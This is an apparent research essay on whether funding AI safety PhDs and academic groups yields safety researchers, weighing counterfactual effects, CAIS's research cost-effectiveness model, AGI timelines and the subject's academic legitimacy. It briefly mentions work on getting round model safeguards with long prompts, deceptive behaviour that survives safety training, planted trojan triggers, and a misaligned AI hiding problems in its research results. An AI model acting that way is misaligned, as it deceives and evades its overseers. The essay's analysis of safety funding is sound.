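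Publications help a little in judging whether someone works on safety. Mu lists two safety papers from 2024 with Anthropic colleagues, one on getting round a model's safeguards with very long prompts and the other on deceptive behaviour that survives safety training. Mu was third of 39 authors on the second, which suggests a substantial part in it. One could reasonably count Mu as a safety researcher on that evidence, though companies don't publish everything their staff work on, and someone who spends most of the year making training runs faster may still appear on a safety paper. People also change projects, so a classification based on 2024 papers may be out of date.

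Even a complete record of someone's working week wouldn't always settle whether their job counts as leakage. Training a model to do what its user asks makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell. Finding the inputs that make a model misbehave is safety research, but the company may need the results before it can release a more powerful model. Some funders think safety researchers do most good where the most advanced models are, because they can test those models and object to a release. A funder who thinks the companies are moving too fast might count the same jobs as partly leakage. These funders disagree about what companies do with safety work.

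Better data would still narrow the 6% to 56% range. Every two years, a funder could ask its former students what share of their time they spend on safety and who would do that work if they left. They may exaggerate their contributions to a former funder, but their answers would be more informative than a job title.

### Committed students and other funders

Much of the gap between CHAI and the rest of the lab is probably due to selection rather than CHAI's funding. Open Philanthropy picked its fellows partly for their interest in making AI's long-term impacts a central focus of their research, and students who apply to CHAI already know what it works on.

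The fellows' profiles fit this explanation. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2021 class, Burns wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy and better aligned with human values, and he later worked for two companies with large safety teams. Davis was interested in applying machine learning advances more widely and speeding up technological progress, and he now sells computing power. These two profiles predicted the fellows' careers fairly well before the fellowship could have had any effect.

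Twelve of the sixteen fellows were already PhD students when they won the fellowship, and universities had already admitted the other four, so it didn't determine who would do a PhD either. Gleave was in his fifth year and had been at CHAI since 2017. The fellowship may have made the end of his PhD easier, but it can't have caused the interests and connections he had already built up.

At least seven of the sixteen fellows had a second source of funding. The Future of Life Institute had awarded its own fellowships to five of the 2022 class, and it split the cost equally with Open Philanthropy. Mu also held a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation. Laidlaw had one from the US defence department's programme for science and engineering students, and deferred Open Philanthropy's award until 2023. If Open Philanthropy had turned down the five fellows it shared with the institute,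 the institute might well have paid the full cost. If so, Open Philanthropy's half freed money for the institute to spend elsewhere and added little to the five fellows' careers.

A fellowship can still change the career of someone who would have done a PhD anyway. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows broad freedom to choose the research they thought most valuable, so a student whose professor's grants were for other subjects could switch to safety. It also planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, which may have mattered most to students with no colleagues who cared about safety.

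Rohin Shah's history shows how hard it is to separate a student's own motivation from the influence of the place. According to CHAI, he began his PhD on the automatic writing of computer programs and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI mattered. CHAI can't claim credit for that conviction, since he held it before he joined. But without a group at Berkeley that worked on safety, he might have had to finish his thesis on the original subject or leave. Hadfield-Menell's research turned towards safety after he arrived at Berkeley, which suggests that the professors had more influence on him than on Shah.

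A fellowship may also benefit students who don't receive it. When it pays for a student whom a professor was already supporting, the professor can use the freed money to admit someone else. That additional student may be the fellowship's real contribution if the professor works on safety, but otherwise the money may support a thesis on an unrelated topic, such as robot hands.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

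A funder can separate the effect of its money from the effect of selecting strong applicants if it keeps the scores of everyone who applied. Reviewers score each application, and the funder pays for those above a cut-off. Applicants just above the cut-off are nearly the same, on average, as those just below it, because a difference of a point or two mostly reflects which reviewers they happened to get. If the two groups then have different careers, the award is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

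Suppose a funder supports everyone who scores 80 or more out of 100, and five years later 75% of the fellows and 15% of the rejected applicants hold safety roles. Suppose also that the share is 50% among applicants who scored 80 or 81, and 40% among those who scored 78 or 79. The effect of the award near the cut-off is then 10 percentage points, and most of the 60-point gap between fellows and rejected applicants comes from the funder choosing people who were already more likely to take safety roles. In practice, researchers also use scores further from the cut-off. They fit one trend to the applicants above it and another to those below, then measure the gap between the two trends at the cut-off.

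Rejected applicants often find money elsewhere, which makes the comparison more useful. Their careers show the counterfactual the funder needs, which is what happens to a promising student without its award, including any other grants they win. The result applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff, so Open Philanthropy could use it to estimate the effect of making the programme slightly larger, but not the effect on its strongest fellow.

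The main obstacle is sample size. A study needs roughly 95 people on each side of the cut-off to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, and nearly 400 on each side for a rise of 10 points. The four fellowship classes from 2019 to 2022 had 34 fellows in total, and many of them were presumably far from the cut-off, so several funders would have to pool their records and agree on how to classify jobs.

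A similar study could test grants to professors, which resemble most academic safety funding more closely than fellowships do. It would compare research groups whose proposals narrowly won with those whose proposals narrowly lost, counting how many of each group's students reached safety roles over the next seven or eight years. This would include students whom professors admitted only because of the grant, whom a study of fellowship applicants would miss. With 60 awards and more than 800 applications, the UK's AI Security Institute is better placed than most funders to try this, provided it keeps track of the professors it turned down.

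### What training grants achieved in medicine

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has awarded enough grants for economists to make this kind of comparison. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren used every application from 1980 to 2000 for the NIH's F32, a training grant for postdocs, and its R01, the standard grant for established researchers.

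Winning either award led to about one additional publication over the following five years, an increase of 20% for the postdocs and 7% for the established researchers. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effects are small partly because scientists who are turned down for one grant find another.

*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) followed people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. It raised the chance of winning an R01, which the study treats as a sign of an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points, or one additional R01 winner for every 16 to 22 fellowships.

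If the Open Phil AI Fellowship had raised its winners' chances of taking a safety role by as much as an NIH fellowship raised the chance of a later award, it would have added about one of its sixteen winners to the field. Even if ten of the sixteen now worked on safety, about nine of them would have done so without the fellowship.

The medical figures may not apply directly to AI safety PhD students. They concern postdocs, who have mostly settled on a subject, whereas PhD students have more to learn and more freedom to change direction. Economists have studied PhD students much less. An NIH fellowship may also help someone win a later NIH award simply because it looks good on the application. Safety employers mostly trust people they know, so they may care less about a prize. Neither study measured whether the award changed the subject someone worked on, which is the most important question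 here.

Jacob and Lefgren's explanation probably carries over, because it depends on how many other funders there are, not on the science. In 2021, a PhD student who wanted to work on safety had few funders to apply to. Committed students now have more options, including short programmes and paid jobs, so one more fellowship for someone already enrolled probably changes less than it did then. An exception may be students whose supervisors are short of money because of cuts in public funding.

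For students who are already committed and have a place, an effect of around 10 points is therefore more plausible than the 33 to 38 points that separate CHAI from its neighbours. The effect could be much larger where a grant creates a place or lets a professor start a safety group in a department without one. In those cases, the student might go into another subject if there were no grant. The NIH studies followed individual applicants, so they can't show how often that happens.

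## How much safety research does a funded PhD yield per dollar?

Even when a grant brings someone into safety research who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the same money might have produced more research if it had paid someone already trained. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit Dan Hendrycks directs, commissioned a model that seems to be the most detailed public attempt to compare these two uses of money. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the model to several student programmes and, for comparison, to directly funding a PhD student and a scientist.

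### How the model measures research

The unit of safety research is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done today by a machine learning scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Research that differs in any of these respects counts for more or less.

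The model adds up a person's research over 60 years:

*QARYs = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt*

The first two factors stay fixed for the whole career, so they sit outside the integral. The others can change from year to year.

Type means the kind of job. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1, so CAIS would give up ten hours of a PhD student's research for one hour from an otherwise similar scientist. Someone who finishes a PhD counts as about 0.67, which is the average of the values for scientist, professor and engineer, weighted by the chance of getting each job. Even a small chance of a professorship can make up most of this average, since a 5% chance would contribute 0.5.

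Ability is 1 for an average researcher and 10 for someone whose hours are worth ten times as much. Relevance is 0 for research that CAIS thinks has little to do with safety, 1 for adversarial robustness and 10 for research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and later activates with a trigger. Productivity rises with experience, and a student halfway through a PhD is about half as productive as they will be at their peak. The time discount reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, so work done five years from now counts for 33% of the same work today. The last factor accounts for people who leave AI altogether.

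A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs produced with it minus the number produced without it. In the modellers' simplest example, $200,000 pays for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and working for 58 years. They would study adversarial robustness with the programme and something irrelevant without it. Ignoring all discounts, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten together are worth 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

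Such estimates fall sharply when modellers allow for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount. For a real scheme of undergraduate research stipends, these adjustments cut the estimate from 18,000 QARYs per $1 million to 340.

All these weights are judgements. The modellers call their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and say most came from a moment's thought, then were adjusted for consistency and for disagreements between CAIS staff and outside practitioners. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the method to events for working researchers. For that paper, the modellers asked practitioners how a programme had changed participants' topics. They concede that this isn't a robust way to estimate something so important, and recommend comparing participants' research before and after the programme with that of a control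 group. A programme's estimated value could differ by a factor of a thousand between two plausible views of which topics matter.

### The student and the scientist

The modellers compared a hypothetical scientist and PhD student, each with ten times average ability. In each case, the funding moves the person from an irrelevant topic to trojans research. A year of work therefore starts at 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, before the other factors reduce it.

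| | Scientist, one year | PhD student, five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Weight for type | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total QARYs | 84 | 8.7 |
| QARYs per $1 million | 170 | 35 |

One of the modellers explained the gap in a reply to a commenter. The scientist loses a little over 10% to the time discount, because the work takes a year, and slightly more for being just below peak productivity. The student loses far more, with a rough calculation of 100 × 0.1 for type × 0.5 for productivity × 5 years × 0.5 for the time discount, which gives 12.5. More exact inputs lower this to about the published figure.

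On these numbers, an outstanding student's whole PhD is worth about five weeks of an outstanding scientist's time. That is probably too low, because the model counts the student's inexperience twice, in the weight of 0.1 and in the productivity factor. The modeller defended the 0.1 by guessing that the average scientist has more than ten times as many citations as the average PhD student, but citations build up over a career, so that ratio partly measures age. If the student's weight were 0.49, the PhD would match the scientist on thesis research alone.

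A more serious problem is that the model counts both benefits only while the funding lasts. This leaves out the graduate's later career, which is the main reason to pay for training. The model does include later careers when it evaluates programmes for undergraduates, which is part of why it estimates 340 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate stipends and 35 for a PhD. The scientist's figure is also incomplete, since someone who moves into safety for a year may stay, but this omission matters less because a funder pays for a scientist mainly to get research now.

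### Adding the years after graduation

CAIS's weights allow a rough estimate of the career omitted after the PhD, though this calculation is not CAIS's own. To match 170 QARYs per $1 million, a $250,000 PhD has to yield 42.5 QARYs. It yields 8.7 while the student is enrolled, so the other 33.8 have to come after graduation. A graduate has a weight of 0.67, so if ability and relevance stay at 10 each, a year of their research yields 67 QARYs before any discount. At that rate, about half a year of safety research after graduation would make up the difference.

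But the graduate doesn't start for five years, when the discount has removed two-thirds of the value, and a new graduate is still below peak productivity. If the discount and the lower productivity together cut a year of work to 0.2 of its full value, that year is worth 13.4 QARYs and the graduate has to work on safety for 2.5 years. Presumably many people who take a safety role stay that long.

This still assumes that every funded student enters safety because of the grant. If only one in five does, that student has to make up for the other four, which takes 12.6 years. Even this is too optimistic, because it uses a constant discount, while the discount in the model grows each year. Research done ten years after graduation counts for less than 4% of the same work today. With the growing discount and productivity at 80% of peak, a career that starts in five years and never ends is worth only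 about 79 QARYs. One-fifth of that is 16, less than half of what the PhD requires.

At CAIS's discount rate, the PhD therefore catches up only if at least 43% of its students do safety research because of the grant. That is well above the roughly 10 percentage points that seemed plausible for already committed students, and even exceeds the whole gap between former CHAI students and the rest of their lab.

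The table shows how many years of safety research each additional graduate would have to do at other discount rates, with both the student's and the scientist's figures adjusted to each rate. "Never" means that even an endless career would not be enough.

| Annual discount | Every student enters because of the grant | Half do | One in five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 3.1 years |
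| 10% | 1.1 years | 2.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 20% | 2.5 years | 8.8 years | Never |
| 30% | Never | Never | Never |

### The assumptions that matter most

The discount rate affects the answer more than anything else. At 0%, a grant that changes one career in five becomes worthwhile after three years, while at 30% a grant that changes all of them never does. CAIS's modellers chose 20% because new research subjects often grow exponentially at first, and someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. They thought 30% was also plausible, but acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than we have now. On that view, later research could be worth more than research today, and training people for it would look very good.

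What the scientist would otherwise have done matters nearly as much. The figure of 170 assumes that they would have done nothing relevant to safety. If half of the scientists a funder could hire would have worked on safety anyway, the figure drops to 85, and a PhD grant that changes one career in five matches that after about seven years. If four-fifths would have, it drops to 34, and the PhD matches that even without any later career. These comparisons assume that the grant changes the student's thesis topic. A funder who applies a stricter counterfactual test to PhD grants than to salaries will get a badly biased answer.

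The length of the PhD makes a large difference. At $50,000 a year, a three-year European PhD breaks even if 16% of its students enter safety because of the grant, compared with 43% for a five-year PhD. The shorter PhD costs less, and its graduates start when research is still worth half as much as research done today. They needn't be less experienced, since they usually do a master's degree first. If a five-year American PhD costs $500,000 including tuition and overheads, it breaks even only if every student enters safety because of the grant and stays for about 16 years.

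Ability and relevance matter much less in comparing the student with the scientist than elsewhere in the model, because they multiply both people's work equally. One commenter looked for the tenfold ability in CAIS's published code and found ability set to 1, but either value gives the same comparison. Relevance matters again if graduates move to less useful topics, as the modellers expect some people in the other student programmes to do after their PhDs.

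The weight of 10 for professors matters more. Four of the 21 former CHAI students hold faculty posts, and they alone would bring the group's average to 1.9 per person, nearly three times CAIS's 0.67. CHAI attracts unusually strong students, so this isn't a fair estimate for PhD students in general, but it would bring the one-in-five case within reach at a 20% discount. The same weight applies to the professor who receives the grant, so if a grant moved a tenth of that professor's own research to safety, it would count as much as employing another scientist full time.

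The break-even calculation also assumes that the graduate's later work costs the funder nothing. That is reasonable if an AI company pays the graduate's salary and the work there is really about safety. If the graduate joins a nonprofit that depends on the original funder, the funder pays for both the training and the research. Training is still worth funding if the nonprofit couldn't otherwise fill the post, and funders' complaints that people are scarcer than good projects suggest that this is often the case. If money were scarce instead, the funder would usually do better to hire the scientist now.

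### A degree that ends in 2031

Students who began American PhDs in autumn 2026 won't finish until about 2031. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that someone who applies in the usual cycle waits almost a year to start, so a grant made now will mostly support people who finish even later.

AI companies expect to need human researchers much less by then. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in September 2026 the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the student who started in 2026 will be in the second year. Fortune (2026) says the planned system could set its own research questions, which is much of what a research lead does. Jack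 Clark of Anthropic told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it was more likely than not that an AI system could make a better version of itself with no human help by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* more cautiously describes such self-improvement as possible but not inevitable.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) argues that even a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving soon shouldn't settle whether to do a PhD. Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a public forecast from the prediction site Metaculus with a median AGI date of July 2027. It gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9% chance that it already existed. Excluding that 9%, and assuming work after AGI is worthless, someone who waits six years keeps 41/91, or 45%, of their expected impact. A PhD that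 more than doubles the value of their later work would then be worth the delay. Lawsen thought the true uncertainty was wider than the forecast implied, and that differences in how well a PhD suits someone could easily matter more than timelines.

PhD students can also produce useful research before their six years are up. Lawsen noted that Collin Burns, one of the 2021 fellows, had written a notable paper by the second year. Someone who skips the PhD also spends their first years in a job learning the basics, so the choice is often between learning them in a PhD and learning them at work.

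Lawsen acknowledged that short timelines are more likely if companies can reach AGI by scaling up current methods, and that universities have trouble working on the largest models. Lawsen also acknowledged that a student can't be sure of finding a thesis topic relevant to alignment, and advised people to check whether they could get a research job straight away before committing to a PhD.

A loss of 55% over six years is about 12.5% a year, well below CAIS's 20%, but it allows only for the chance that AGI makes the work useless. One commenter objected that the safety field was growing by 40% or more a year, so an additional person matters more now than later. The commenter estimated that a year of work today could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work ten years from now, equivalent to a discount of roughly 10% to 21% a year. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so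 a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten.

Lawsen replied that researchers close to AGI will know better what it looks like, and that experienced leads may become more useful as a growing field fills with juniors who need direction. These are good reasons to prefer the lower end of the commenter's range for someone training to be a research lead, but the growth of the field still matters. At 10% for growth and 12.5% for AGI, the combined discount is about 21%, which is enough to rule out the one-in-five case in the table.

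Forecasters now disagree so widely about when AGI will arrive that it could account for almost none of the discount or most of it. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median probability of 80% that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does arrive, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. That implies roughly a one-in-five chance overall by 2039, or less than 2% a year. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

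The two groups are forecasting different things. The panel counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms strong professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could transform safety research long before it met that standard. The panel also seems to have underestimated recent progress. Its experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that no group's forecasts were reliable enough to rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

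### What automation does to research leads

Safety employers expect research judgement to become more valuable as AI takes over routine experiments, and OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. By mid-August 2026, its researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, but people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

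Suppose a research lead spends one day a week choosing and judging experiments and four days running them. If AI runs the experiments, the lead can direct five projects instead of one. If this made a graduate's work worth five times as much, it would exactly offset the fact that a grant changes only one career in five, and at CAIS's discount the grant would break even after 2.5 years instead of never. The real gain would probably be smaller, because five projects need more computing power than one and the lead would spend some time checking the results.

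*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether AI can already judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and one proposal scored clearly higher than the other. Other researchers preferred the higher-scoring proposal about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the models were close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

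That is encouraging for anyone learning to lead research, but it may not stay true until 2031. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points. The test also measures only agreement with experts, so it can't show whether the humans' favourite proposals would have led to better research.

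If AI learns to choose and judge research as well as a good lead, most of the return on training disappears from then on. A 2031 graduate who had only one useful year before then would fall short of the break-even time at CAIS's discount, even if the grant deserved all the credit. Some people would still need enough judgement to check the AI's safety research, because a badly aligned system could choose the wrong questions or hide a problem in its results. OpenAI itself wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision. The need for supervision could keep a smaller number of very good research leads valuable for longer than ordinary researchers.

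AI may also shorten the training. If AI agents let a student test an idea in two weeks, rather than the six months in Gleave's argument, the student finds out much sooner whether it was good and might develop judgement in two or three years instead of five. A funder could gain as much from this as from funding a European PhD, but only if universities let students finish early or students are willing to leave without the degree.

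*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* warns that a PhD can lock someone in for three to seven years, but it also says that quitting is underrated and recommends treating a PhD as something to try for a while. At CAIS's prices, a student who leaves for a safety role after two years costs $100,000, instead of $250,000 for a five-year PhD, and starts that role three years sooner. A funder worried about short timelines could tell students that it will count leaving early for a safety role as a success.

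## Has academic funding made alignment a respected research subject?

At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate, a graduate's later research often doesn't justify the PhD grant, so the case for funding professors must rest partly on other returns, above all academic legitimacy. Some signs that a subject has gained legitimacy are easy to observe. Departments hire professors in it and teach courses on it, the main conferences accept papers about it, and public agencies fund it. Researchers in neighbouring subjects also stop thinking it odd.

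Funders want legitimacy mainly for the recruits, public money and political influence it might bring. A thesis topic is a safer choice for a student if future hiring committees take it seriously, and a research council can defend a grant more easily if senior scientists vouch for the subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that the slow habits of academic science, such as years of training, earn scientists much public trust. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it isn't a neutral observer of the safety field, though the article is fairly critical of the field.

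### From fringe to fashionable

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

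These are two people's memories, but counts of papers support them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers at AI conferences in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share of papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as social bias, stayed between 5% and 7%. There were nine times as many ethics papers as safety papers in 2020, but slightly fewer in 2025. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences, so safety researchers mostly publish where their colleagues will see the work.

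*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Safety's share of accepted papers there grew more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, and especially fast between 2023 and 2024. The 6.4% figure is more informative than this multiple, which is so large mostly because the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers in 2019.

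Companies still devote a larger share of their papers to the subject than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading universities and companies between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 14% of the universities' papers (438 of 3,140) and 20% of the companies' (255 of 1,272).

Researchers' opinions changed earlier than their publications did. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked authors at machine learning conferences whether society should give AI safety research more priority. In 2016, 49% said it should, compared with 69% in summer 2022 and about 70% in autumn 2023. Most people invited didn't reply, and those who cared about safety may have been more likely to respond. Respondents could also want society to prioritize safety research without wanting their own departments to hire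 people who do it.

Nobody seems to have published a count of new faculty posts or courses in alignment. This gap matters because a permanent post is one of the most expensive commitments a department can make. New research centres are easier to find. *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* (Fox) reports that the University of California San Diego opened one in October 2026 to study alignment, evaluation and human oversight. The centre brings in the arts and humanities as well as computing.

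New York State launched a centre two weeks later, with Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research, as interim co-director. The appointment of such a senior administrator suggests that Columbia considers the subject respectable. But *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the centre's 80 or more researchers will stay at their home institutions and share the state's computing facilities. The centre may therefore create few new posts.

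Machine learning researchers have largely accepted safety research, but ethics researchers, who study harms from the same systems, mostly work apart from it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped the connections among 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. About 83% of the connections were within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of those between the two.

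The hoped-for interest from students and governments has also arrived. Applications to MATS, a short training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Governments support the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for which more than 100 experts reviewed the evidence on AI's risks. Academic respectability may have helped with both, but the AI boom would have attracted students and worried governments anyway.

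### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project provides the best recent evidence of how many established academics will publicly associate themselves with alignment. The institute opened it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, a large sum for the subject at the time. Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

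UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) called for expertise from many fields, including researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Applicants had six weeks to submit a first outline. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers chose 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the total.

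Some of the winners were already known for work far outside alignment. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They will model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and how that changes if its designers make it remember some things and forget others. Surya Ganguli and Eva Silverstein, physicists at Stanford, are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict and steer the outcome of training.

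None of these four needed to work on alignment to get a good job. Their involvement probably raises the field's standing among economists and physicists more than another paper from a group that has always worked on safety would. That is a separate question from whether newcomers like them change their research or only relabel it.

The number of applications is less impressive than it looks, because academics apply for many grants that interest them only moderately, and a first outline takes much less work than a full proposal. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that a call on a neighbouring subject, protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks, also drew more than 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000. The institute hasn't said how many of the 800 applicants were new to alignment, which would be the most useful number for judging the project's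 reach.

The British government was already worried about advanced AI and had set up an institute before it paid academics to work on alignment through the Alignment Project. The project is therefore not a clear case of academic respect leading to public money. New York's centre may have similar origins. State safety and transparency rules take effect in January (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026), and a government that has to enforce such rules needs independent experts whether or not other academics respect the subject.

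Public money can also stop quickly. When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer, but it later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. An economist who used one of these grants to write their first alignment paper may have to return to other work when the grant runs out.

### Grants or ChatGPT?

Funders had supported university alignment groups for years before the subject became fashionable, so they could plausibly claim some of the credit, but other events over the same period may also have raised its standing. ChatGPT made language models famous at the end of 2022. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in machine learning, began warning the public that AI could become catastrophically dangerous. Ordinary users could also watch chatbots invent facts, threaten people or give dangerous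 instructions after a cleverly worded request.

| Year | Grants | Other events | Signs of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHAI opens at Berkeley | | 49% of surveyed researchers want more priority for safety |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy's $16.6 million round, with 19 of 24 recipients in academia | ChatGPT appears in November | 69% in the summer survey |
| 2023 | | Hinton and Bengio warn the public | About 70% in the autumn survey |
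| 2024 | | | Safety's share of papers rises especially fast |
| 2025 | Alignment Project opens | | Safety reaches 6.4% of papers |
| 2026 | Alignment Project funds 60 projects | | New centres in San Diego and New York |

The timing of the sharp rise in papers fits both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them. Researchers submitted most of the 2024 conference papers between September 2023 and May 2024, roughly 10 to 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, which is about how long it takes to change topic, run experiments and write them up. These submissions also came one and a half to two years after Open Philanthropy announced its 2022 round, when students on those grants would have had their first results.

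ChatGPT cannot have caused the earlier change in opinion, because the survey figure had already reached 69% by summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and hardly moved afterwards. Funding, the general speed of progress, and GPT-3, the much weaker language model OpenAI released in 2020, may all have contributed.

Many researchers may already have thought safety deserved more work, though few did any until deployed models gave them something to test. This would fit both sets of dates. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post, wrote that publishing at a serious AI conference generally requires showing that a method works or explaining something people have already observed. Before chatbots, alignment researchers often had neither a system to fix nor a failure to explain. In *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*, CoRe Safe AI, a Carnegie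 Mellon research centre funded by Coefficient Giving, similarly describes early work as partly theoretical and says that capable models made concrete experiments possible.

#### Who paid for the papers?

Acknowledgements in papers are better evidence than dates. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a dedicated safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. These organisations and funders therefore account directly for about 15% of the increase. The share due to academic safety funding is smaller, because some of the 150 papers come from nonprofits. Open Philanthropy was the most frequently credited philanthropic funder over the whole period, with 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10.

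Authors sometimes forget to thank a funder, and one funded paper can lead to many unfunded ones. For example, a new way to trick a chatbot may prompt dozens of groups to propose defences. But grants would explain more than half of the growth only if each additional funded paper led, on average, to more than two others that nobody would otherwise have written. A few influential papers may have done that, but such a high average seems unlikely because so many researchers had begun working on chatbots anyway.

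Growth in China also suggests that grants weren't the main cause. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* reports that articles with a Chinese author increased by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 139% for Germany and 66% for the United States. American foundations presumably paid for very little of the Chinese work. However, the observatory defines safety much more broadly than the conference studies do, and Chinese AI research overall was growing quickly.

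In a few places, public attention has drawn academics to AI safety without a grant. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, written by a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, describes a faculty member there who wanted to design a course that would include scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is better than they are at a task). Four other faculty members had started to read about AI's existential risks. The student attributed this to public interest and correctly predicted that many more academics would follow.

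Money did draw some people in. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained half-jokingly why language researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Students mattered as well as grants, and many students came because of the excitement about language models.

The other possible causes aren't fully independent of funding either. Open Philanthropy funded safety research by Bengio's group in 2017, six years before his public warnings. Bengio has said that ChatGPT changed his mind about how soon AI might become dangerous, so the grant probably wasn't decisive. But the grant may have meant that he already knew the arguments when he had a reason to worry about them.

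Grants probably mattered most before 2022, when they kept a few university groups working on a subject that most colleagues ignored. When demand grew, those groups could supply supervisors and methods that would otherwise have taken years to develop. A grant now adds much less legitimacy in mainstream machine learning, where interest is already high. It could add more in a discipline or country where alignment is still unfamiliar, or for conceptual work that doesn't suit quick experiments.

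### Fields that philanthropists built

Other subjects have gained respect in a similar way, after funders prepared a small field and later events made it important. Luke Muehlhauser studied several of them for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), and concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for professorships, fellowships and conferences, often work.

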